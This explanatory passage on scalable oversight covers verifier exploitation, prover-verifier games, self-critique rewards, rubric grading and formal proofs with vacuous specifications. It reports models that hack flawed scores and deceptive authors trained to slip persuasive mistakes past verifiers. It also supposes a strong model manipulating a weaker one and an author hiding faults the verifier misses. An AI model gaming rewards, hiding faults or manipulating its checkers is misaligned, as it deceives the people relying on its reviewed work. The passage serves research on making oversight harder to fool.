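Another way to limit the damage is to optimise less. In the staff-time example, stopping at 100 candidates gives a better result than continuing to 1,000. During training, developers can stop early or penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Such a penalty did not prevent reward hacking in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Moya and colleagues point out that the penalty adds no information about which approved answers are wrong, so it can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing correct ones. Stopping early has a similar problem, because the reviewer's scores may keep rising after the real quality has begun to fall.

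Developers can also look for exploitable errors before training begins. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action. A program could calculate which facts had determined each decision, so the researchers could score each explanation exactly. They compared this score with several flawed ones.

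One flawed score didn't penalise irrelevant reasons, and in a test before training it was higher for the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. After training on it, the model's explanations scored 0.940 on average, but their true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised true quality to 0.871. Random scoring errors only weakened the training, since the model couldn't learn to exploit them. The researchers could predict these outcomes from how often a score ranked the worse explanation higher, whether it tended to be too high, and a short trial run. Training on the score that didn't penalise irrelevant reasons did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied.

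An AI judge did no harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, unlike the judges that Liu and colleagues tested. But the experiment ran for only 150 training steps, whereas the strategy that fooled the reasoning judges began to spread quickly after about 700 to 1,000. A short trial can therefore end before an exploit appears that longer training would produce.

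## Training models to write proposals that can be checked by reading

Audits and retraining make a reviewer harder to fool. Developers can also train the model that writes proposals to make its mistakes easier to find, which could help even if the reviewer doesn't improve.

### What makes a proposal legible

A *legible proposal* is one written so that a less capable reader can tell whether it is right. Clear writing isn't enough, because a wrong proposal can be just as clear. Suppose a school problem reads: "Ana has 12 apples, which is 4 more than Ben has. How many do they have together?" A model answers:

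> Ana has 12 apples. The difference is 4, so Ben has 12 + 4 = 16. Together they have 12 + 16 = 28 apples.

The model added the 4 when it should have subtracted it. The correct answer is that Ben has 8 apples and the total is 20. A reader in a hurry could easily approve the model's answer because the tone is confident, both sums are correct and every step comes with a reason. A longer explanation might not help, just as accurate comments didn't help programmers judge assertions.

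Now suppose every solution must end by checking its numbers against the question. The right solution would show that Ben's 8 plus 4 makes Ana's 12. The wrong one would have to include the false sum 16 plus 4 makes 12 or leave out the check, and a reader would probably notice either.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines this property with two conditions. *Completeness* means that the author's solutions are correct and the reviewer accepts them. *Soundness* means that the reviewer rejects every wrong solution, even when an equally capable author is trying to deceive it. No real reviewer meets either condition perfectly, so in practice the aim is for the reviewer to rarely reject an honest author's correct solutions and rarely accept a deceptive author's wrong ones.

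They also distinguish legibility from *explainability*, which concerns how the model reached its answer. A model might truthfully explain that it guessed, which wouldn't help anyone check the guess. A legible solution lets the reader check the answer however the model found it.

### Prover-verifier training

Kirchner's team, then at OpenAI, first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school maths problems, not for making its solutions easy to check. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

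The researchers then trained the model in a game with a much smaller verifier. The model played two authors, depending on its instructions. The helpful author tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and the deceptive author tried to write wrong ones that it would accept. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem, and used half of the problems to train the verifier and half to train the author. Each round had four steps:

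1. The verifier learned from right and wrong solutions to the same problems, and had to give the right ones higher scores. In the first round, these solutions came from the author before any training in the game.

2. The researchers froze the verifier. The author received a problem and a randomly chosen role, and wrote several solutions.

3. The verifier scored each solution, and a program checked the final answer. The author's reward depended on both.

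4. The researchers added the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's examples. Both models then started the next round from their original versions, so only the verifier's examples changed between rounds.

To calculate the reward, the researchers subtracted the average score of the group from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average earned −1. One above the average earned the difference if its answer suited the role, and lost the same amount if it didn't. For example, four solutions might earn these rewards:

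| Final answer | Score compared with the average | Reward for the helpful author | Reward for the deceptive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful author loses a point when its solution is correct but unconvincing, so it has to learn to write solutions that the verifier can recognise as correct. Training an author on a reviewer's verdicts usually makes it more persuasive as a side effect. Here the deceptive author deliberately produces persuasive mistakes, and the verifier learns from them. If the deceptive author can copy a confident tone, the verifier learns to give that tone little weight, and the helpful author has to rely on features that are hard to fake in a wrong solution.

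Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving the author a fixed penalty whenever its answer didn't suit its role, however convincing it was. This worked less well. They suspect the two authors quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

### What the game did for human readers

As the rounds went on, the deceptive author needed more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while a later solution might contain just one subtle mistake, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem.

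The researchers again gave people 45 seconds for each solution. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful author's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. People became worse at judging the deceptive author's solutions, though the researchers warn that this test was a pilot study with design flaws.

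The changes that made solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for the people to check, even though the people had played no part in the training. The usual problem is the reverse, where an author that learns to fool one reviewer also fools others.

The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the author. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the author did badly. When the verifier was as large as the author, it did not become harder to fool in later rounds. The researchers note that better settings might have fixed either problem.

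This training helps reviewers trace many steps, because a mistake is easier to see in a well-structured solution. It doesn't supply facts from outside the text, though school maths problems rarely need them. It also requires problems with known answers. Finally, 45-second judgements of short solutions are weak evidence of how well people would review a long plan.

### The accuracy cost and how to avoid it

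Training for legibility reduced accuracy. The helpful author solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correct answers (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. A developer whose customers mainly want right answers might not accept it.

Kirchner's team suggested that one model could solve a problem however worked best, and another could make the solution readable. Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution for a small verifier and had to keep the solver's final answer. A deceptive translator received the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

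| Author | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single author trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so it could hardly have reduced accuracy much. It is less certain that its versions are easier to check. They became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. The ordinary game's 22.3% may also overstate the tax, because the single author had to write its solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of its low score. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

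The translator has to preserve the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and this solver was wrong 43% of the time. The translator therefore lost points if it made a wrong answer look more convincing than average. Separating the two jobs also spares developers from having to train the solver's own reasoning to look good. Kirchner and colleagues worried that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

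Mathematicians and AI companies already write different versions of a result for different readers. Anthropic (2026) published one of Claude's mathematical results as a paper, as a version for a proof checker, and as a shorter informal note. Claude later revised the paper to make the proof clearer.

### Rewarding an author for finding its own faults

A program can check the final answer to a school maths problem, but a proof may have no answer apart from the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and criticise them before submitting them.

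They first trained a verifier to list the faults in AI-written proofs and predict the scores mathematicians had given them. The mathematicians scored each proof as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs, so if it predicted 0.5 for a proof they had scored 0, its reward was 0.5.

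A verifier could still earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while listing faults that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings, so part of the rise may come from criticisms that were more persuasive but not more accurate.

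The author then learned to write a proof followed by its own list of faults and its own score. Without this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its criticism

The proof score comes from the verifier. If the criticism gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

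| Verifier's score | Author's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The formula encourages honesty only about faults that the verifier can find. For those faults, admitting one earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing it earns the highest. If the author knows of a serious fault that the verifier has missed, admitting it reduces the reward from 1.00 to 0.76, as the last row shows.

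The verifier therefore has to keep improving as the author does. Shao and colleagues had it check each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. A proof with confirmed faults got the lowest score that had enough confirmed criticisms behind it, and a proof got 1 if no reading found a real fault. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced the mathematicians'. Spot checks showed good agreement with experts, but if every reading missed a fault, the label would have trained the verifier to approve the flawed proof.

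The finished model solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. For each of the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the final proofs. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and in the other proofs the model's own checks had usually found the real faults.

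When an author lists the faults in its own proof, a reviewer knows where to look, which removes one of the main obstacles to reading a long proof. But the evidence comes from competition problems, and research proofs can be harder to check, as was the case with the faulty draft on the Manin constant conjecture.

### Research plans scored against a checklist

Training a model to write research plans is harder, because carrying out each plan could take months. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used published papers instead. A model read each paper and extracted a research goal and a *rubric*, which lists ten things a good plan should include. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions language models receive for using software tools. One rubric item, which the goal didn't mention, required the plan to decide when to stop revising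 the instructions by comparing successive versions.

The model being trained saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model, Qwen3-30B, graded the plan using the rubric. A rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of items that counted, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. Without a length limit, plans grew much longer during training, because a longer plan is likely to cover more items.

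The researchers then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
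| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

On average, the experts scored the plans 7.31 out of 10 before training and 7.89 after. The trained plans were more thorough but also more complicated and, if anything, less clear. The method can therefore train models through judgments made by reading their plans, but it doesn't make those plans easier to understand.

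The complexity probably came from a weakness in the frozen copy that graded the plans. During training, its efficiency scores for the plans rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that supplied no rewards, fell. After about 120 training steps, the frozen copy's overall scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer tracked them. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the frozen copy's scores. The researchers used the version from step 100.

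Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% is the experts' forecast of the results. When researchers did carry out AI-written ideas in the earlier study by Si and colleagues, ratings fell sharply.

A rubric gives the grader ten narrow questions instead of one broad one, along with knowledge from the finished research that the plan's author doesn't have. This makes plans easier to grade during training, but a reviewer of a new plan has no such rubric because it comes from a paper about the completed work.

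### Code that comes with a proof

Some authors can hand over a proof that a program can check, so that a person doesn't need to read the work at all. For code, the process has four steps:

1. Somebody writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do.
2. A model writes the program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted checking program goes through the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid.
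4. A person reads only the specification.

The software researcher Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that having the model prove its code correct would be better than having people review the code. It wouldn't matter if the model made up nonsense, because the proof checker would reject the proof and the model would have to try again. A persuasive style wouldn't help an invalid proof pass the checker either.

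A reader who understands a theorem's statement knows what its proof establishes, even if the proof is far too long to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of proof in 11 days. The project's report adds that most of this code is not yet in a form that Mathlib, the community's shared library of proofs, would accept. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2.

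In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, applied the method to 123 widely used software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, including those a fuzz test never tries.

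The proofs cover 239 of these tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They guarantee that each compiled test program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

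A checked proof removes the obstacles of length and of tracing many steps, and it can establish that something never happens. However, it doesn't supply missing facts. These proofs describe programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and a reader can't tell from the proof whether a real machine behaves like the model.

### How a wrong specification defeats the proof

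A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. A library that read every date as 1 January 1970 could still satisfy the guarantee. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term *logic bugs* for cases in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. The trading program with the moving stop had a bug of this kind. The paper notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

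A more detailed specification can rule out such bugs, but only if it is right. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, such as 7 for [5, 3, 7]. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example in which the specification requires only that the result is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets it, and the checker accepts the proof. Other specifications look better but still let wrong programs through:

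| Specification | Wrong program that meets it | Result for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always returns 0 | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Returns the largest number plus 1 | 8 |
| The result is in the list | Returns the first number | 5 |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None | |

In each case the proof is valid, and the fault is in the only part that a person reads.

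A specification can also be missing altogether. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those contained no statement about what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only other things, such as that the program would finish. Someone who saw only the 99.1% could easily think that nearly all the programs were correct.

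Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects a proof unless it refers to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs that passed this check still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from faulty tests, but many probably come from specifications that don't match the request. They recommend checking that the specification rejects some wrong results. The specification for the largest number would fail this test if it accepted 0 for [5, 3, 7].

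People don't reliably notice such faults. An assertion is a small specification, and in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers approved about half of the incorrect ones. The method leaves reviewers much less to read, but a mistake in what remains can be just as serious.

Some practices make that reading easier. The blogger gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, keeps theorem statements in a separate folder, so that people can read them without the proofs and a tool can confirm that the proofs match them. Category, a blockchain software company, chose a main property that fits in one sentence: any transaction the system accepts must be able to pay its fees when it runs. When a model translates existing code, the old program can serve as the specification, because the new one should behave the same way. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that generates such specifications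 automatically. However, any bugs in the old program become part of the specification.

Other requirements may be impossible to specify. Nobody has a formal definition of a useful research plan or a pleasant website, for example. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026), who teaches this language for describing and checking software designs, points out that people need to come up with a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+ can't express some properties at all.

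### Writing for a weaker reader to carry on

Another approach is to test whether a weaker reader can use a proposal. In a comment on the MONA blog post, Caleb Biddulph described a scheme in which a strong model does part of the thinking and a weaker, trusted model finishes the task. Training changes only the strong model, whose reward depends on how well the weaker one does.

In Byrnes's airplane example, the strong model might propose asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its bolts. The weaker model can continue from the answer only if the proposal also explains which temperatures would make the bolts too brittle and which bolts to use instead. The reward therefore encourages the strong model to write down facts that the weaker model doesn't know. This partly solves the problem of missing facts, and might answer Byrnes's objection that a reviewer can't judge a step without having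 followed the project.

However, the method requires letting the weaker model finish the task, so the reward depends on an outcome. Biddulph acknowledged that the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into carrying out a multi-step hack, as the agent did to the frozen copy in the loan experiment. Another participant thought the weaker model would have to be very reliable at rejecting bad suggestions.

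The discussion also covered an approval-based version, in which the weaker model asks questions about a proposal and then rates it without anyone carrying it out. The strong model would eventually learn to answer the questions in advance, which would make its proposals more complete. This works only if developers don't also train the weaker model on results, because that would teach it to accept whatever earned the most reward, including hacks. None of these suggestions came with an experiment.

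### Predictions that somebody can score later

If an experiment's result depends partly on chance, a reader can't determine it from even a perfectly legible proposal. But the author can state a prediction, such as a 60% chance that a change will improve a program's score. After the experiment, readers can grade the prediction with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

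Suppose the author believes the chance is 60%. If it says 60%, its expected score is 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)², or 0.24. If it exaggerates and says 90%, its expected score is 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)², or 0.33. Training an author to get low scores therefore discourages exaggeration. A reviewer can also check how often the author's earlier 60% predictions came true to decide how much weight to give the next one. The outcome is still uncertain, but the reviewer doesn't have to work out the odds from the text alone.

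An author optimized only for its Brier score may propose experiments with obvious results, such as testing a change that does nothing. If it also carries out the experiment, it can make its prediction come true. Using the score as a reward would also weaken MONA's protection, as it would with audit results, so it is safer to use the score only to inform reviewers.

Some predictions can be checked quickly. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its written reasoning lets a reader predict how it would answer altered versions of the same question. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. A reader would expect the same decision if only the applicant's nationality changed. If the decision changes, the reasoning has misled the reader and the model gets a lower reward.

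The method is meant to expose models that rely on irrelevant cues, hack their rewards or flatter users. It gives a reviewer information about the model that the text wouldn't otherwise contain. But it improves explainability more than legibility, because a model can describe its reasons accurately and still be wrong about the loan.
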